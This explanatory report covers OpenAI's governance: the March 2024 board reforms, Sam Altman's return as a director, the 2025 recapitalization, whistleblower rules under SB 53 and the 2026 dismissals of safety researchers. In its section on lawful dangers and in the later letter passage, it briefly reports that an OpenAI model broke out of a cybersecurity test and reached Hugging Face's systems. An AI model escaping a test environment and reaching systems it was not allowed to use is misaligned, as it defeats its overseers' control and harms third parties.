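# OpenAI's March 2024 governance reforms and Sam Altman's return to the board

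## OpenAI's structure and the announcement of 8 March 2024

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research organization in December 2015, and a nonprofit board has governed it ever since. On 8 March 2024 that board announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. It also elected three new directors and returned the chief executive, Sam Altman, to the board, sixteen weeks after an earlier board had dismissed him.

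Altman invests in other companies, and OpenAI has done business with some of them. A chief executive in that position may gain from both sides of a deal. The usual safeguard is for the board to know about his interest and decide without him, so its effectiveness depends largely on who sits on OpenAI's board and what rules they follow.

### Directors, officers and their duties

A director is a member of a corporation's board, which has the final say over the corporation's affairs. An officer is an executive whom the board appoints to run the business from day to day. The OpenAI nonprofit's first bylaws, which took effect in January 2016 and were filed with California's charity registry with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), follow this usual division. The board exercises all the corporation's powers and can remove any officer with or without cause. The president, as chief executive,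 supervises the business subject to the board's control. One person can be both a director and an officer, as Altman was until November 2023, when he lost both positions. He later regained them at separate times.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the interests they serve ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, directors serve the company and its stockholders, who elect them. The OpenAI nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. According to the Delaware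 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries here are "all of humanity". Because these beneficiaries cannot vote directors out, the attorneys general of Delaware and California are the main outsiders who can hold the board to its duties.

A conflict of interest arises when a director or officer has a personal stake that could affect a decision they make for the company. Having one is not misconduct. Under the 2016 bylaws, a contract between OpenAI and a business in which a director had an interest could be valid if directors without a stake approved it knowing the facts, or if it was fair to OpenAI. The bylaws also required directors and officers to follow any conflict-of-interest policy OpenAI adopted, but did not specify what it should contain.

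### A nonprofit board above a capped-profit company

The directors were also the nonprofit's only voting members under those bylaws. They elected one another by majority, with one vote each, and could remove a colleague at any time without cause. The bylaws capped the board at seven, but OpenAI listed eight directors in March 2019, so it must have changed part of the text by then. The board still chose its own members, however. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, describes a majority of directors as able to add or remove members, and the board as answerable only to itself.

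OpenAI created its for-profit side in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It set up OpenAI LP, a company in which outsiders could invest for a limited return. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, came first, even at the expense of their own stake. The limited liability company that later housed the business had a similar clause in its operating agreement. As quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the clause gives the duty to the mission precedence over any obligation to generate a profit.

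In 2019, OpenAI also described two rules about directors' financial stakes in the partnership. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes at one time, and only directors without them could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. The rules did not cover a director who owned no part of OpenAI but a large part of one of its suppliers. The bylaws and whatever conflict policy was in force applied in that case.

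By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders of OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chairman and the company's president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Any four members could outvote the other two on anything, including whether to remove them from the board. Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion, had no vote.

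On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. OpenAI said that day that Altman was dismissed because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman resigned as president. As Fortune (2023) reported, Microsoft then announced that the two men would lead a new research team there, and hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to leave. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take both back. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat. On 8 December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and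 interviewed dozens of people.

The episode exposed a gap between the board's legal and practical control. The bylaws gave the directors the power to dismiss the chief executive, and WilmerHale later concluded that they had acted within their discretion. But they could not keep Altman out once the staff and the largest investor had taken his side.

### What OpenAI announced on 8 March 2024

OpenAI published two posts on 8 March 2024. In one, the board reported the outcome of the WilmerHale review and listed its governance changes. In the other, OpenAI (2024) introduced the new directors but omitted the governance changes.

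| Item | What OpenAI published that day |
|---|---|
| Corporate governance guidelines | One line stating that the board had adopted a new set; no text |
| Conflict of Interest Policy | One line stating that the board was strengthening it; no text |
| Whistleblower hotline | One line: anonymous, open to all employees and contractors; no procedure |
| Board committees | One line naming a Mission & Strategy committee among "additional" committees; no charters or members |
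| Three new directors | Names and full biographies |
| Altman's return to the board | One sentence in each post |
| WilmerHale's review | A summary of the findings |

OpenAI described the four governance changes in about fifty words. A board's guidelines normally set out how it works, such as how it judges whether a director is independent of management, but OpenAI gave no such detail. The word "strengthening" implies that a conflict policy already existed, but OpenAI did not say what had changed in it or who now had to disclose what to whom. It was more specific about the hotline, saying who could use it and promising them anonymity, though it did not say who would receive their reports. Of the committees, it named only Mission & Strategy, whose task was to implement and advance the core mission. OpenAI did not announce the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions,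 until 28 May (OpenAI, 2024).

There are ordinary reasons for such brevity. Companies often announce a policy before they release it, and the board said it would continue its work on governance procedures. Still, four one-line descriptions are evidence that the board made certain decisions, but very little evidence of what those decisions require of anyone.

OpenAI said much more about the new directors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, had run the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020 and before that the University of California, San Francisco. Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, had been general counsel of Sony Corporation and president of Sony Entertainment. Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart and had earlier headed the Facebook app. OpenAI also listed their other board seats: Pfizer for Desmond-Hellmann, Paramount Global and two smaller public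 companies for Seligman, and Shopify for Simo. With Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo and Altman, they made a board of seven, and Altman was its only OpenAI executive. In the same announcement, the board endorsed Brockman as a leader of the company, but he did not regain his seat.

OpenAI published no biography of Altman, and neither post mentioned his holdings in other companies. His return to the board resulted from the review. On the special committee's recommendation, the board endorsed the decision to rehire him and Brockman and expressed full confidence in both.

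The summary of the review is the only document from that day with substantial information about the events of November. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the earlier board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The earlier directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not describe that conduct, and the summary does not mention outside investments. The public therefore was not told why the conflict policy needed strengthening, or whether any particular conflict had prompted the change.

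### The recapitalization of October 2025

Nineteen months later OpenAI changed the structure to which those rules applied. In December 2024 it had proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its owners. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 the nonprofit's board changed course. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office in a letter that the nonprofit would keep control and become a significant shareholder. Neither attorney general objected to the revised plan, and OpenAI completed it on 28 October 2025.

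The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business belongs to a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. All owners hold ordinary stock without profit caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held 26 percent (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

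The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, the Class N common stock. Its 26 percent holding would not give it control by itself. Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and it can also remove them.

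The Foundation shares the power to remove directors with other stockholders, which is easy to miss in OpenAI's own description. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, under which stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, these other stockholders would have needed about nine-tenths of their combined shares to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes at closing. The threshold becomes easier to reach if new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake. The Foundation would choose the successor to any director the stockholders removed.

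No outsider gained a comparable say in choosing the Foundation's own board. Under the 2016 bylaws, the sitting directors chose their fellow directors, and the California memorandum does not transfer that power to anyone else.

Foundation directors must act to further the mission. On questions of safety and security, directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, but they can weigh those interests on other business. Not For Private Gain describes this as a significant retreat from the old structure, in which the mission came before profit in every kind of decision. Even when a director has a conflict of interest, the mission-only rule would rarely govern a contract to buy chips or electricity, because such a contract is ordinary business unless it raises a safety or security issue.

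The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have mostly the same directors. In November 2026 the Foundation had eleven: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Altman, the retired general Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Summers and Simo had left. Nine of the eleven, including Altman, also serve on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, as Delaware and California required. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board alone. This brought the number of Foundation-only directors to two, as Delaware had demanded within a year. Kolter and Christiano attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as non-voting observers.

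OpenAI says the two boards overlap to avoid fragmented governance. Its critics answer that the power to hire and fire directors means little when the people who hold it would be using it on themselves. The number of shared directors supports the critics' argument, at least for disputes in which the two boards' duties conflict. The attorneys general evidently recognized the problem, since California required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each.

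The same memorandum turned parts of the March 2024 package into contractual obligations to California. It requires OpenAI to have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies, but it does not define "robust" or require OpenAI to publish them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its guidelines. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The Group's board decides who meets that test. The memorandum binds OpenAI until both parties agree in writing to end it, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

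## The whistleblower hotline and the rules on raising concerns

OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline in March 2024. Such a hotline, usually a telephone line or a web form, lets people inside an organization report suspected wrongdoing without going through their managers. Directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive and the people who report to him, and they cannot easily tell what those people have left out. An employee who works on a supply contract, or who sees colleagues skip a safety test, may know something the directors do not. The hotline helps directors only if the reports reach them and employees can use it without risking their jobs or savings.

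### What happens to a report

OpenAI opened the hotline to all its employees and contractors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, warns that developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements to protect people they do not employ, such as contractors. OpenAI did not mention former employees. They no longer had a manager to fear, but until May 2024 they had other reasons to keep quiet.

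OpenAI promised anonymity without explaining how it would work. A company can tell the staff who receive a report not to pass on the whistleblower's name, or it can hire an outside firm to take the report, withhold the name and relay questions under a case number. The outside firm is safer because nobody at the company has the name. Neither method helps much if the report's content reveals who wrote it, as it might if the report is about a contract that only four or five people negotiated.

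The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a company listed on a US stock exchange to set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. OpenAI was privately held in March 2024, so it did not have this duty and had more freedom than listed companies to decide who received hotline reports.

OpenAI later published a Raising Concerns Policy, which outlines how employees can raise issues, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe risks, refers employees to that policy. Under a clause reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), any employee can use the policy to report a possible breach of the framework or a problem with how OpenAI applies it. OpenAI promises to "track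 and appropriately investigate" such reports and to take proportionate corrective action if they are well founded. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's advice on them, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. The group is an internal panel. An employee who suspects a problem can therefore check part of the record before deciding whether to report it.

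The clause leaves much to OpenAI's discretion. It names no investigator and sets no deadline, and "appropriately" could describe a single conversation or a month-long inquiry by outside lawyers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 25 percent for its speak-up culture because the company's safety framework guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. But that score is weak evidence about the Raising Concerns Policy itself, since it rates the framework, which only refers to the policy.

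Neither the March announcement nor the framework's clause specifies when a report goes to the board or provides a separate route for reports about the chief executive. The lack of a separate route matters a great deal for conflicts of interest. If reports go to the company's own lawyers, the people receiving them ultimately work for Altman. No director would see a complaint that he had taken part in a deal with a company he partly owned unless those lawyers passed it on. The usual remedy is to send allegations against a chief executive straight to an independent director or a board committee.

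### The exit agreements and the employees' response

Ten weeks after OpenAI announced the hotline, the news site Vox revealed that the company had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, declined to sign even though he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

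These agreements weakened the hotline even though they applied to people who were leaving. An employee whose internal report leads to no action can normally resign and speak publicly, which gives the company a reason to take the report seriously. OpenAI employees who spoke out after resigning risked losing their equity, which is most of what many start-up employees own.

On 18 May 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should never have been in the company's documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published corporate papers from April 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. The signature shows that the terms had come before him a year earlier, though not that he had read them. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel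 their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticize it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, credit the retreat to media coverage and say the law offered little protection.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to create an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. They argued that companies should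 not punish employees who made risk-related information public after such processes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. This met only part of the signatories' request, which was for a verifiably anonymous process that extended beyond the company. Employees who use the hotline still have to trust OpenAI, because OpenAI runs it and can change its rules.

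In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's employee agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. They also alleged that the agreements' ban on criticizing the company had no exception for reports to the SEC. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by using a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This reply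 addressed the ban on criticism more directly than the alleged consent requirement.

The SEC rule covers only securities law. It would apply to a concern that OpenAI had misled investors about a deal with one of Altman's companies, but probably not to a concern that a new model was dangerous, unless OpenAI had also misled investors about the danger.

### Why lawful dangers are harder to report

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. Federal law protects private-sector employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but has no single statute covering them. California's general rule, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees who reasonably believe their information reveals a violation of law and report it to the government or to someone at the company with authority over the matter. Sayidali and colleagues describe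 most other states' laws as similarly limited, with New York as an exception.

One reason for drawing the line at illegality is that a court can compare reported conduct with a statute. To decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, it would need technical evidence and perhaps a view on an unsettled scientific question. Employers also have a fair interest in keeping secrets from leaking whenever an employee disagrees with a decision.

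Legislators have written few rules about what an AI model may do or how a company must test it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. This may be plainly risky and break the company's promises without violating any law. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an employee had foreseen the danger and warned a government body, the employee's protection would have been unclear.

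The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, and courts have not required them to show that a catastrophe is coming. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply that standard to AI companies and cover dangers to national security as well. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, with contractors added. Both versions would bar companies from making employees agree in advance to settle whistleblower disputes in private arbitration. Both were still proposals in August 2026.

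Conflicts of interest don't clearly belong to either category. Having one is not misconduct, so an employee who learns that Altman owns part of a supplier has not necessarily learned of anything illegal. The employee may not know whether Altman disclosed the stake or stayed out of the negotiations, and a breach of OpenAI's conflict policy is not necessarily a breach of his legal duties. Section 1102.5 protects employees who reasonably but wrongly believe the law was broken, but they still have to hold that belief, and most people who work on chip or electricity contracts are not experts in Delaware's law on directors' duties.

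### What California has required since January 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its fullest duties apply to OpenAI and other large frontier developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. An agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 would break this rule if it blocked those routes, but a promise not to criticize the company in the press would not, because the press is not a protected recipient.

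SB 53 protects reports on two subjects. The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticize this threshold as far higher than the federal standard. The second is a violation of SB 53 itself, which an employee can report without showing that a catastrophe was possible. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that skips its own protocol may be breaking the law, and an employee who reports this can be protected. SB 53 has thus closed much of the gap that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* identified, at least where a company breaks a promise made in its published framework.

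Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments, which also weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Safety researchers are covered, but accountants, procurement managers and contractors, who are the most likely to see a conflict of interest, generally are not.

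Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This duty does not apply to an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report.

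This exception is the closest the law comes to a procedure for complaints about Altman, who is both an officer and a director. The other directors should see a covered employee's allegation against him within about three months, and OpenAI does not have to show it to him. But the exception does not forbid anyone to tell him about it or require an investigator from outside his chain of command.

OpenAI has two boards, and the quarterly reports go to the directors of whichever entity is the developer under SB 53. If that is OpenAI Group, the law does not entitle Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, to see the reports, because he is only an observer on its board. He may well see them at board meetings anyway.

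| Stage | OpenAI's March 2024 announcement and Preparedness Framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Hotline: all employees and contractors. Framework: any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Subject | Hotline: no limit given. Framework: breaches of the framework and problems in applying it | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 |
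| Anonymity | Promised for the hotline | Required |
| Investigation | Promised in the framework; no investigator named | Company must report on its progress; no investigator named |
| Updates to the reporter | None promised | Monthly |
| Reports to directors | None promised | At least quarterly |
| Report about the chief executive | No separate route | No duty to share it with him |

OpenAI's hotline is open to more people and covers more subjects than SB 53, but the law makes follow-up more certain. When a covered employee reports a concern under SB 53, OpenAI must now send that employee monthly updates and inform the directors, whether it uses the original hotline or another channel. A finance employee with a concern about Altman's investments can also use the hotline, but has no right under SB 53 to that follow-up.

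Even a covered employee may struggle to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said her objections were unrelated to her dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell which account is right. Under SB 53, once an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. This helps only employees whose reports the law protects, and a product's effect on children may fall well short of a catastrophic risk.

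### Outside safety groups and the dismissals of 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). They had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization, which OpenAI did not name. The researchers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, but the company disputed this (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

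In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they did not go beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation group, during its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. They say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for that inquiry while it was under way, and that he tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. The technical staff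 did not remove it, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. The people dismissed probably did not qualify as whistleblowers under the law. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who said that California protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company. Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups, doubted that there should be one, and withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were justified. SB 53 would not have changed their legal status, because its list of recipients also leaves out outside evaluators.

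The letter does not rest on whistleblower law. It describes its writers' outside contacts as part of their normal work, and the dispute is over what OpenAI had authorized. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI contradicted itself. Altman had said on 12 September that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea, and within three weeks the company had dismissed people who worked with such evaluators. Koch and his co-writers, who help AI whistleblowers, read the case as evidence against letting AI companies police themselves. The public facts do not settle whether they are right. At least some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company may have good reason to guard even from evaluators it trusts, and Nolan found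 no clear link between the material and the security incidents that OpenAI had been slow to disclose.

The three researchers' more modest complaint, that employees no longer know what is allowed, is harder to dismiss. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. If people who worked closely with executives and evaluators could misjudge the rules, or reasonably believe they had followed them, others are likely to avoid such contact altogether. Employees unsure whether OpenAI will treat a conversation as collaboration or as a leak may also hesitate to use its hotline, even with a strong promise of anonymity.

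OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on the hotline, such as how many reports it receives, how many it upholds or how many reach the board. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the SB 53 reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. That report will not show how often people use OpenAI's hotline.

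## Altman's return to the board

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board on 8 March 2024. He had run the company without a seat since late November 2023, so the effect of his return depends on what a seat adds to a chief executive's powers. For example, a whistleblower report that reaches the full board now also reaches him, unless the other directors keep it from him.

### What a director has that a chief executive lacks

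The nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, which OpenAI has since amended at least in part, are still the fullest public account of a director's powers. Under those bylaws, directors vote on ordinary board business, changes to the bylaws and the annual election of directors. A chief executive with a seat can therefore vote each year on the people who supervise him.

A director also has a right to attend board meetings. The bylaws require 48 hours' notice of a meeting by telephone or electronic message, or four days by post. The notice must give the date, place and time but need not state the purpose. The board can act without meeting only if every director consents in writing, so any director can force a meeting by withholding consent. A chief executive without a seat has no right to notice and cannot block a written decision. He usually attends meetings anyway, but the directors can ask him to leave.

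The right to information matters less for Altman than for most directors. Under the bylaws, a director can examine the corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the position, but a chief executive already has most of them. He gains access to the board's own papers, such as minutes and legal advice. However, Delaware courts let directors withhold legal advice from a colleague whose interests openly conflict with the company's, for instance by giving the matter to a committee with its own lawyers.

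Altman was already a fiduciary before he rejoined the board, because officers of Delaware corporations owe duties of care and loyalty. As a director, he also owes those duties when he votes and when he oversees management, including himself.

In March 2024, the directors could have offered Altman the lesser position of non-voting observer. An observer attends meetings and receives papers, but has no vote and generally none of a director's duties. When the board reinstated Altman in November 2023, Microsoft was to join it as an observer (Fortune, 2023). Kolter and Christiano now have that status on OpenAI Group's board.

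### The arguments over the seat

The board gave no separate reason for making Altman a director again. Taylor said the directors had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI, which explains why they kept Altman as chief executive. OpenAI's only statement about the seat was that Altman would rejoin the board "as CEO", which suggests that the directors thought the seat came with the job. Brockman received the same endorsement but no seat, which is consistent with this.

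Altman's return to the board was in line with convention at large American companies, where the chief executive almost always has a seat, often as the only executive. OpenAI started out in a similar way. Its 2017 filing with California's charity registry lists its president, Christopher Clark, as a director. Charities vary more, and at many the chief executive attends board meetings without a vote. OpenAI's board governed a charity that controlled one of the world's most valuable start-ups, so neither convention fits it exactly.

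Supporters of the convention that chief executives sit on their company's board argue that a seat makes them explain themselves to the other directors in person, share what they know and take responsibility for the board's decisions. Taylor and Summers defended Altman in *The Economist* in May 2024, writing that he had been forthcoming with them through six months of nearly daily contact. But he was not on the board for more than half of that time, so their account is better evidence that he was candid than that he needed a seat.

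Taylor and Summers were replying to Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, who had written in the same magazine that his reinstatement to the board was a bad sign for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. Toner also said in a podcast interview that month that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. Altman was a director at the time, so if she is right, his seat on the board did not keep the other directors informed. Neither pair was neutral, since Toner and McCauley had lost their own seats in the dispute and Taylor and Summers had just endorsed Altman.

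A broader objection would apply to any chief executive who sits on the board that has to assess him, set his pay and, if necessary, dismiss him. Directors may hold back criticism while he is in the room, and he may learn early that opposition is forming. To avoid this, many boards meet for part of the time without executives, but he still has a vote on who the other directors are.

An observer seat would provide almost as much information and accountability as a full board seat, but it would not give Altman a vote. In March 2024, the board did not explain why he needed one.

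### Who has joined and left

The board grew from seven members to ten in less than a year. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August, and Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior managing director at the investment company BlackRock, joined in January 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, took Ogunlesi's appointment as a sign that the nonprofit saw making profits as its main purpose, though one financier among ten directors is weak evidence for that.

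Simo and Summers then left the board. Simo agreed in May 2025 to run OpenAI's applications business and had left the board by the October recapitalization. Had she stayed, the board would have had a second executive, who reported to Altman. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists her among the senior executives leaving OpenAI in August 2026. Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after a congressional committee released emails between him and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

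David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interprets their appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers, and Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI profiles both companies on its website.

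The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The Foundation said that in his government role he would take no part in model evaluations or in any matter involving OpenAI.

Of the directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo remains on the board (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). Six of the ten other current directors on the Foundation's board joined after Altman regained his vote. How he voted on their appointments is not public, and his vote may never have been decisive. Still, directors may find it harder to dismiss a chief executive who helped choose them.

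### Counting the votes

The table below assumes that every director attends and that a simple majority decides, the rule in the 2016 bylaws and Delaware's default for corporations. It also assumes that Altman leaves the meeting when he recuses himself. Under the bylaws, a director who stays but does not vote still counts as present, which can raise the number of votes needed.

| Date and board | Directors | Majority with Altman voting | Majority with Altman recused |
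|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Late November 2023 to 7 March 2024 | 3 | Altman had no vote | 2 of 3 |
| 8 March 2024 | 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| January 2025 | 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| 28 October 2025, Foundation | 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| 28 October 2025, OpenAI Group | 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| November 2026, Foundation | 11 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| November 2026, OpenAI Group | 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 8 |

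Both boards now have an odd number of members, so Altman's recusal does not lower the number of votes a proposal needs. If he recuses himself from a vote on a proposal he supports, one more of his colleagues must approve it. On OpenAI Group's board, for example, it would need the votes of five of his eight colleagues instead of four.

When the board had ten members in early 2025, however, Altman's recusal made it easier for the other directors to decide against his wishes. A proposal he opposed needed votes from six of his nine colleagues if he voted against it, but only five if he recused himself.

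Altman's return to the board in March 2024 did not itself raise the number of votes needed to dismiss him. That number rose from two to four because three new directors also joined. Without Altman, a board of the other six would still have needed four votes. In November 2023, outvoting him took four of his five fellow directors. OpenAI Group's board would now need five of eight votes.

These figures are for full attendance. Under the 2016 bylaws, a valid meeting needs only a majority of the directors in office, and a director with a conflict counts toward that majority. Six of the Foundation's eleven directors could therefore hold a meeting, and four of those six could carry a decision.

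### One chief executive on two boards

The recapitalization put Altman on both the board that supervises him and the board that chooses the supervising board's members. He appears to have no executive post at the Foundation. The Foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not named one by mid-year, according to Inside Philanthropy. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation's part-time directors may therefore have to rely largely on Altman's managers for information about the business.

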